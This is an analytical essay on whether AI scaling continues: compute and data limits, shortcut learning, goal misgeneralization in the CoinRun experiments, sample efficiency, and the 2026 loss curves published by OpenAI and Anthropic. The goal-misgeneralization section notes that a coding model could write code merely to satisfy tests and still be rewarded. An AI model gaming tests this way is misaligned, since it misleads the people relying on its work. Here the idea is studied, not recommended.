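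Inference has been getting cheaper, too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they drew on. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half for thirty times as many tokens to cost what the original number did. But demand may absorb the savings. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

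### Smaller models that overtake larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who has worked at Google and the Canadian company Cohere, thinks the money is being spent on the wrong things. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. A year later, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

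Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having less than 5% of its parameters. According to the investor's blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and found a systematic trend of compact models overtaking larger predecessors. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as finetuning on instructions, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

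The comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability and that an expensive model can lose its lead quickly, but not that more compute has stopped helping. The smaller models in her examples are also newer, so they benefited from better data and methods, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher this way, and DeepMind chose its size by following a scaling law. A test of whether scaling itself is failing would have to keep the data and methods fixed and vary only the compute.

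The cost of serving customers also pushed developers towards smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists the surge in demand after GPT-4 as one of four causes of the trend. Distilling a small model also requires a larger one, which someone has to pay for first. Hooker has a stake in the question, because she and a co-founder raised $50 million for a start-up built on the premise that efficient training methods will beat sheer quantities of data and energy (*Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom*, 2026).

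### More from the same inputs

Hooker's examples also support the main reply to the argument about money. If better methods let a small model do the work of a large one, a fixed budget goes further every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Combined with the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware, this gives a developer the equivalent of ten times the compute about every 20 months without spending more.

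The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval for the halving time of about 2 to 22 months. At the slow end, the same tenfold gain would take more than three years, and progress on a fixed budget would be only about half as fast as the central estimate implies.

Better methods can also get more out of limited data, through careful selection, synthetic text or repetition. Ni and colleagues' fitted law predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model of the kind they studied could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss on new text began to rise. But each pass uses more compute, so repetition eases the shortage of text while making training more expensive.

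It is also unclear whether researchers would keep finding better methods if budgets stopped growing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute. A commenter replied that researchers found the three biggest advances it discusses, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), in experiments about ten million times smaller than a current frontier run. Small experiments may be enough to find an idea, but developers still have to learn which ideas work at full scale. If learning that requires large test runs, a limit on spending would eventually slow the efficiency gains too.

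Scaling may have more room left than the worked example suggests. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the first row of the cost table. With total compute spending near $40 billion a year, Anthropic could probably afford the first tenfold increase and perhaps, after another year or two of growth, the second.

### Evidence that would refute the view

Supporters of this view expect models to improve for as long as budgets multiply and new text remains, so a better model next year would not refute it. A stronger test would be whether a developer could stop increasing either its spending or its data and still improve its models at the old rate.

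Testing the data limit would mean training successively larger models on the same stock of human writing. If their loss on new text kept falling as fast as the Chinchilla law predicts for fresh data, the fixed supply of writing would not be much of a limit. Testing the money limit would require a company's spending to level off for several years, and the limit would be in doubt if its models still improved as quickly as before. Nobody can run that test on Anthropic or OpenAI while their spending is growing three- or fourfold a year. If each generation of models earned enough to pay for the next, budgets could keep multiplying for a while, which would delay the limit without disproving it.

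Ord's forecast is easier to test, at least for AI developers. Once RL compute has passed pre-training compute, a developer could train the same base model with ten times as much RL compute and compare the results at an equal number of reasoning tokens. Large gains from several such increases in a row would be strong evidence against the forecast. Outsiders can't make this comparison because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for each stage.

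Unreleased models are even harder to interpret. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from late 2024, accepted reports that many laboratories had trained larger models without releasing them, but found it less clear what to conclude. A company might shelve a model because it gained too little from the extra compute, or because it was too expensive to serve. The second reason would support the argument about money but would not show whether the text is running out.

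## The view that models learn only what they are trained on

Even a developer with unlimited text and money would have to choose what to train a model on. Some researchers think this choice matters more than the amount of training, because a model improves at the kinds of task it is trained on and much less at others. On this view, spending more on training gives a model more skills but does not make it better at learning.

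Few people hold the view literally. Language models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and OpenAI's models have solved mathematics problems whose answers nobody knew. The serious claim is about how far models can apply a skill beyond the examples they learned it from, and how many new examples they need for each further skill. Sutskever, who told the NeurIPS conference that there is only one internet, has since made this claim. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, has argued for a version of it in writing. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on the same idea.

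### Many solutions fit the same data

A training program computes loss or reward only on the training examples and tasks. Two models that behave identically on those get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere and only one would behave as the developers wanted.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. One of their examples is a standard model of how a disease spreads, in which the early growth rate equals the number of people each patient infects per day, minus one divided by the number of days a patient stays infectious. If each patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, cases grow at a rate of 0.3 − 1/10, or 0.2 a day. If each patient infects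 0.7 people a day for two days, the rate is 0.7 − 1/2, which is also 0.2.

The early case counts look the same in both epidemics, so a forecaster could fit either one perfectly. But the equations predict that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. More precise early counts wouldn't help distinguish the epidemics, because the two forecasts are the same for those weeks.

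The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

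They also tested a bigger classifier, which its developers had pre-trained on 300 million images. It did far better on pixelated photographs, averaging 55.5%, and its copies differed by less. When the researchers altered the contrast, the bigger classifier also had a much higher average (46.2% against 9.1%), but the standard deviation across copies more than doubled, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Scale made the classifiers more robust but did not fully determine how each copy would respond to unfamiliar changes, even though the copies of the bigger model all started from the same pre-trained network.

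Language models of the time had the same weakness. The team pre-trained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and finetuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But on sentences designed to expose reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs, some versions followed the real proportions of women in each occupation about twice as closely as others.

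### Why training finds shortcuts

Underspecification means that training can produce an unwanted solution, and it often does because the unwanted solution is easier to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

Their simplest example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

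The same problem occurs with real data. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

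Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks like the grass detector do generalize, but not in the direction their designers intended. The detector generalizes very well to new pictures of grass. Animals do this too. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, which puzzled researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The researchers later discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

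Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not reliably remove shortcuts, because many of the misleading patterns exist in the world too. A million more photographs of cows will mostly show cows on grass. Some will show cows elsewhere, but whether those few are enough to remove the shortcut depends on how strongly training rewards classifying them correctly.

### The coin at the end of the level

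Reinforcement learning has its own well-known example, from small agents that learned to play simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't just memorize a route. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

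The agent became good at the game. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it. It ran past the coin, avoided the enemies and carried on to the end of the level. Two policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) would have earned the same reward in training:

| Policy | Reward with the coin at the far right | Reward with the coin elsewhere |
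|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Keep going right | 10 | 10 if the coin happens to lie on the route, otherwise 0 |

The program computed rewards only for the situation in the middle column, where the policies are indistinguishable. The reward was correct, and the agent had earned as much of it as possible. "Keep going right" was apparently easier to learn, perhaps because it doesn't require recognizing a coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

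The researchers then examined the critic, a second network used in training to estimate how much reward the agent could still expect. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The agent's behavior didn't quite match these estimates. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

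Later work on the same game supports this reading. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the standard agent's successes could therefore have been accidents. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

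These older experiments used small networks that started with no knowledge. A modern language model has been trained on text about coins and games, and a user can tell it in words to fetch the coin, which wasn't possible with the CoinRun agent. That agent's skills also transferred well to levels it had never seen, and only its goal was wrong. The logic of the table still applies to larger models. If a coding model's tests always pass when its code is correct and fail when it isn't, a model that writes correct code and one that writes code to satisfy the tests get the same reward.

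### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever applied a similar argument to current models in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025. He was puzzled that models did well on difficult tests but made elementary mistakes at work. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

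Sutskever's explanation starts with how developers choose training tasks. Pre-training required little choice, because developers used all the text they could get. For RL they have to choose environments, and he suspects that they often take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. If skills carry over only slightly to tasks outside training, test scores will rise much faster than usefulness.

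Sutskever compared models to students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve short, well-defined problems. One student practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best in the world. Another practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student "but even more", because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations on them.

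The comparison fits the pattern Sutskever wants to explain, but doesn't show that the pattern has this cause. The second student may have been more talented from the start, in which case the extra 9,900 hours did the first student no harm. When Patel asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. Poor performance at work also has other possible causes, such as missing information about a company's code, and test scores can rise because the models are getting better.

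Sutskever claimed more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called super obvious. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform them, and expected progress to depend on new research. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by then to pursue its own approach, so he has inside knowledge and an incentive to think that the established approach falls short.

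### Two hundred million words

Patel later tried to quantify the difference in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argued that models have improved mainly because developers keep adding more and better data, and that sample efficiency, the amount a learner gains from each example, shows little sign of improvement.

He estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 500,000 times as much.

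The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency because the model learns far more. It picks up dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and chemistry, while an 18-year-old knows very little of any of these. Nobody has a good way to correct for this. Patel also accepts that counting what people see, hear and touch would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could reduce the gap to about a thousandfold. But he argues that blind and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

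Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of learners with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars. That mileage isn't the amount Waymo needed to reach a given standard, because the total keeps growing as its cars carry passengers. Patel still puts the gap in driving at a thousandfold or more, even after counting a teenager's 16 years of physical experience as training.

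Could larger models close the gap? Patel's answer uses the Chinchilla law. At the best split of compute, the law's model-size term is β/α times its data term, and an infinitely large model would remove the model-size term altogether. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss, which means the developer could reduce the training text by this factor:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

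The published constants give a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to about ten, and the corrected constants give 7.1. So a model of unlimited size would still need at least a tenth of the text, while people manage with a thousandth or less. If the law holds, making today's kind of model bigger can't make it as sample-efficient as a person.

The calculation is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because it only estimates how much text a model needs to reach a given loss when it learns from scratch. It doesn't cover how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill, and that number could fall with scale even if pre-training stays inefficient. Loss is also an odd way to compare models with people, who are probably much worse at predicting the next token.

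Patel's evidence about new skills is therefore more relevant. He says AI developers still pay hundreds of experts to provide examples of a single skill for a model that has already been pre-trained. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Patel also says GRPO may run hundreds or thousands of attempts at one exercise, which a student might do once or twice. The spending on experts shows that developers find more examples worth buying, but not how well the model would have done with a tenth of them.

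### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019) formalized this concern in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring AI by its skill at particular tasks, because a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, but a chess program's strength is much better evidence of its developers' abilities than of its own ability to learn.

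Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of experience, and how much new situations differ from the ones it practised on. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilful is more intelligent.

His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. The learner uses training examples to generate a "skill program", which then handles new situations by itself. When a network is trained to play a game, the training algorithm is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. By that standard, a model that scores very well after a vast training run might be a very good skill program produced by a rather inefficient learner. But a language model can also learn from examples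 in its prompt, so it is partly a skill program and partly a learner. Its efficiency as a learner has to be measured separately from how efficiently it was trained.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, though it accepts that doing so is a sign of intelligence. Chollet designed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, to test for intelligence as he defines it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that his approach is hard to satisfy by adding data, but that the puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. In any case, a definition can't show that a limit exists, because a system could be unintelligent in Chollet's sense and still do most of the work people want done.

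### What evolution supplied

Comparing models with people may be unfair, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Amodei replies that pre-training does for a model some of what evolution did for people, which would explain why a model needs so much more text than a child does.

Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained model. The genome is about 3 gigabytes, and 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings and objectives of the learning process, and that a person still learns the equivalent of a model's parameters in one lifetime. Chollet likewise calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth channel that can pass on only information that stays stable over long periods and affects survival.

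But a small amount of information can be very valuable. According to Chollet, people learn some things so efficiently because of inborn assumptions. He cites research suggesting that people are born with a basic sense of number and geometry, and that they expect objects to persist and agents to have goals. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but he doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better learning method. But mathematics could build on the inborn sense of number and geometry, so Sutskever's examples don't rule out an evolutionary head start.

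Evolution can explain why models need more training data than people do, but the gap remains. If pre-training stands in for evolution, a pre-trained model should learn new skills with about as little practice as a person needs. Amodei and Patel disagree about whether it does, and comparing how much practice models and people need for each new skill would do more to settle this than any count of total training tokens.

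### Making every useful task a trained one

The best reply to this view is that even if models improve mainly on what they practise, developers could still train them on nearly every task that customers will pay for, and customers wouldn't notice that the models generalise poorly. This claim is weaker than Amodei's, since he expects broad training to also produce ability on tasks outside the training.

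CoinRun gives some support to both claims. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. Even a little variety meant that always going right failed in some of the training levels. Robotics researchers get a similar benefit from varying colours, textures and lighting in simulations.

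The variety has to be in the right features, though. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, which taught the agent to handle new layouts but not to look for the coin. The experimenters could fix this because they knew which feature to vary. In a maze game where an agent searched for cheese, Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, and its training was consistent with either choice. A developer training a model for office work has to anticipate many such ambiguities, most of them much harder to notice than one between colour and shape.

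The economics support the reply, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Patel says that a person who needed to read every public code repository before writing a program would be unemployable, but a model's training cost is spread over all its uses. If a skill cost $50 million to add and customers used it a billion times, the training would add five cents to each use. Patel accepts that this could make inefficient training very profitable, and he takes AI companies' rising revenue as a sign that it already does.

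The calculation works less well for rare tasks. At the same price, a skill that 10,000 customers each need only once would cost $5,000 per use. Many jobs combine common tasks with a steady stream of unusual ones, and Patel thinks that even software engineers face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. If he is right, broad training could automate a large share of most jobs and leave people to do the rest, which would vary with the job as much as with the model.

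### A task that nobody trained for

Supporters of this view can explain away almost any success by suggesting that the training data contained something similar. This is hard to disprove because there are trillions of tokens to search. Sutskever told Patel that it is very difficult to understand how a model relies on its pre-training data. The view therefore risks becoming unfalsifiable unless its supporters say beforehand which tasks count as new.

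A fair test would use tasks invented after the model's training ended, such as a board game with unfamiliar rules or a new programming language. Models and people new to the task would get the same instructions and the same amount of practice. If models learned as much as people did across many such tasks, that would refute the claim that they generalize much worse than people, however much data they were originally trained on. The test would need more than one format, because developers can generate practice problems for any test once they know its format.

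Developers could run a different test on their own models by keeping the training tasks fixed, increasing only the compute, and measuring ability on tasks unlike any of those in training. If this view is right, the gains should be mostly on the trained tasks. If ability on the distant tasks kept rising at a similar rate, more compute would be producing a better learner, and Sutskever would be wrong about the hundredfold increase. A model that did more jobs each year wouldn't settle the question, since its developers might have trained it for each of them.

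## Is pre-training still improving, and does its loss predict ability?

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pre-training was still improving at the largest companies, because developers kept the losses of their commercial models secret. OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November, when Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits tied to loss. Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. The argument that scaling still works assumes that loss keeps falling and that a lower loss makes a model more able, and the published figures are relevant to both claims.

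### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's press account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. GPT-3.5's perplexity was 2.7, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the unreleased model's was 2.1.

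All of these losses are far below the floor of 1.7 or 1.8 in the Chinchilla formula. Code has a lower irreducible loss than prose because so much of it is easy to predict, such as brackets, indentation and names that appeared a few lines earlier. Pachocki lists two weaknesses of the measure: nobody knows how low the floor for code is, and loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

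He chose code because OpenAI relies most on this test to judge progress in pre-training. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training text makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly twice the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's pre-training has clearly improved by this measure, but very unevenly. As Mowshowitz reads the graph, steady progress resumed only with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as the much older GPT-4.5.

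### How sharp was the acceleration?

In an analysis METR published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. According to 机器之心, METR put the plausible range for the speed-up at about 4 to 10 times.

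Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months if the faster rate continues, or in about one and a half to two and a half years if the slower one does.

The sevenfold figure depends partly on which models one compares. The earlier average decline of 0.022 a year combines a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long stretch of little change afterwards. GPT-4.5 also had a much lower loss than the models released just after it, so some of the fall in 2026 only returned to a level that OpenAI had already reached once with an expensive model. If one counts only record lows, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is still an acceleration, but closer to fourfold.

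The 13 models whose losses OpenAI published may also come from fewer than 13 pre-training runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built both on one base model. A company that releases several products from the same base will seem to have stopped improving its pre-training, even if its next run is going well.

### A lasting change or a backlog?

Pachocki credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and compute, but adds that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If those contributions grow, the faster rate could last or increase.

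Anthropic's curve gives this reading some independent support. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell at a rate of about 0.016 a year from the first of those Sonnets to Mythos Preview, and 2.7 times as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model.

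That comparison probably overstates the change. The later period includes unreleased models, which account for about half of its fall in loss. The earlier period includes only released models, whose results appear on the graph months after training. But Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, and Anthropic measured loss on different text from OpenAI, so a quirk of OpenAI's codebase is unlikely to explain the whole change. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. A loss of 0.25 at Anthropic may be no better than 0.76 at OpenAI.

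The main rival explanation, which gw argued for on LessWrong, is that OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems and released two years of delayed improvements at once. gw also points out that five or six months passed between Spud, the model from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one such run, or for several that overlapped.

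A rough calculation shows how large a backlog this would require. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for better methods and data, so that a method that halves the compute needed for a result counts as a doubling. If loss on code follows the same power of compute as in Gundlach and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla law, the increase in effective compute needed to go from a loss of L₁ to L₂ is:

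((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/0.155)

The table applies this to the fall from 0.90, about where GPT-4o was, to 0.76, for several assumed values of the floor, E.

| Assumed irreducible loss on OpenAI's code | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 16 times |
| 0.60 | 58 times |
| 0.65 | 200 times |

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone would have multiplied effective compute by about 13 over the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. A training run ten times larger would bring the total to about 130, enough for every row of the table except the last. These numbers are only rough, because the exponent comes from ordinary text and may be wrong for code.

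On this calculation, the total improvement since GPT-4o is about what ordinary progress in methods and hardware would produce, but unusually, most of it came within a year. This favours the backlog explanation, at least for OpenAI, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI-assisted research. If the backlog explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements. The unreleased model doesn't show a slowdown yet. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months' progress at the faster rate.

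### Could the measurement be misleading?

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz says Toby Ord is concerned that the shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

One possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose a model's errors on a line of code add up to 12. If the tokenizer cuts the line into 12 tokens, the loss is 1.0. If a newer tokenizer with longer tokens cuts the line into 10, the loss is 1.2, even though the model predicted the line equally well.

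OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large, for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published losses correct for the switch. If o200k splits code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 becomes 0.96 per o200k token. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05, and almost none of that improvement would appear in the published figures. An uncorrected switch would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and so exaggerate the acceleration. It wouldn't produce the later fall in loss unless OpenAI then switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

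The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, which can make the average loss misleading. But every model is tested on the same code, so most of the sampling error cancels out when comparing two models. Repeated falls in loss are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of code could matter more. If OpenAI put a larger share of code in the training data for its 2026 models, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on everything else. Pachocki's reason for excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3 applies here too, because a model's loss on code depends both on how much code it trained on and on its general ability.

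Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they thought comparing loss on a fixed text would be unfair, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets instead. They found that better data had improved compute efficiency about three times as much as better model designs had, although they tested only small training runs. If the same is true at OpenAI, changes in its data could account for a large part of its curve. Some of those changes would have made the models better in general, and others only better at code.

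OpenAI could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenizer problem. Losses on novels, news and several languages would show whether the improvement extends beyond code. If the loss on those texts also fell several times faster in 2026, it would be hard to dismiss the improvement as an artefact.

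Telling a backlog from a lasting acceleration mainly requires knowing the compute, data and finishing date of each pre-training run. If the 2026 models lie on the same scaling curve as GPT-4 but used more compute, they improved because delayed hardware arrived. If they lie well below that curve, the methods or data improved, and OpenAI could find out when by training small models with the recipes of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If there was a backlog of research, those small models would improve steadily over the years when the released models hardly changed. Outsiders who lack this information will have to wait for the losses of the next few models.

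### Equal losses and unequal scores

Even a real acceleration in pre-training would matter little if lower loss did not make models more useful. In the post that disclosed Anthropic's curve, Kaplan addressed this by comparing loss with a measure of ability based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. An index can cover a wider range because it estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as IQ tests do. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the size of a step on such a scale depends on the assumptions behind it, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as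 a rise from 170 to 180. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. Press reports of Kaplan's post, including those by 机器之心, IT之家 and 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026), give the same main figures, apart from rounding.

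| Model | Pre-training loss, on the developer's own test text | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and the Sonnet models gained more than 10. Better pre-training, as measured by loss, can't explain these gains. Kaplan attributes them to RL. The reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, so some of the gain comes from using more compute during the test.

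Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A base model with a loss of 0.904 could support a score of at least 127, and how much higher it could score depended on what OpenAI did with it afterwards.

### The case of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the strongest apparent counterexample to treating loss as a measure of ability, because it scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a better base model. But o3 also had far more RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

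GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher, so the model with the better base did better, as Pachocki's argument implies. The two may also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scores about four points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. It was still a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 may well have been more able overall but worse at the work customers most wanted done.

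GPT-4.5 was not especially good at programming, even though OpenAI measures loss on code. Predicting the next token of someone else's program is easier than writing a working program, because the model always continues from correct code. When it writes a program itself, it continues from its own output and has to notice and repair its own mistakes. RL trains a model directly on writing working programs.

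### Faster at different times

OpenAI's loss and its models' ability did not start improving faster at about the same time, as they should have if loss were a good guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on RL and reasoning models. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4o and o3. In 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, METR found no acceleration of similar size in its ECI scores, according to 机器之心.

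Kaplan's figures show the same pattern. OpenAI's score rose from 127 to 149 in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 points a year. Growth then slowed to 17 points a year over the next 19 months or so, reaching 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, although the loss fell by 0.14 in that time.

The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's ECI scores did not start rising twice as fast until late 2025. People have attributed Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later. If so, the index mostly reflects when each company adopted reasoning training, and outsiders can learn little from it about each company's pre-training.

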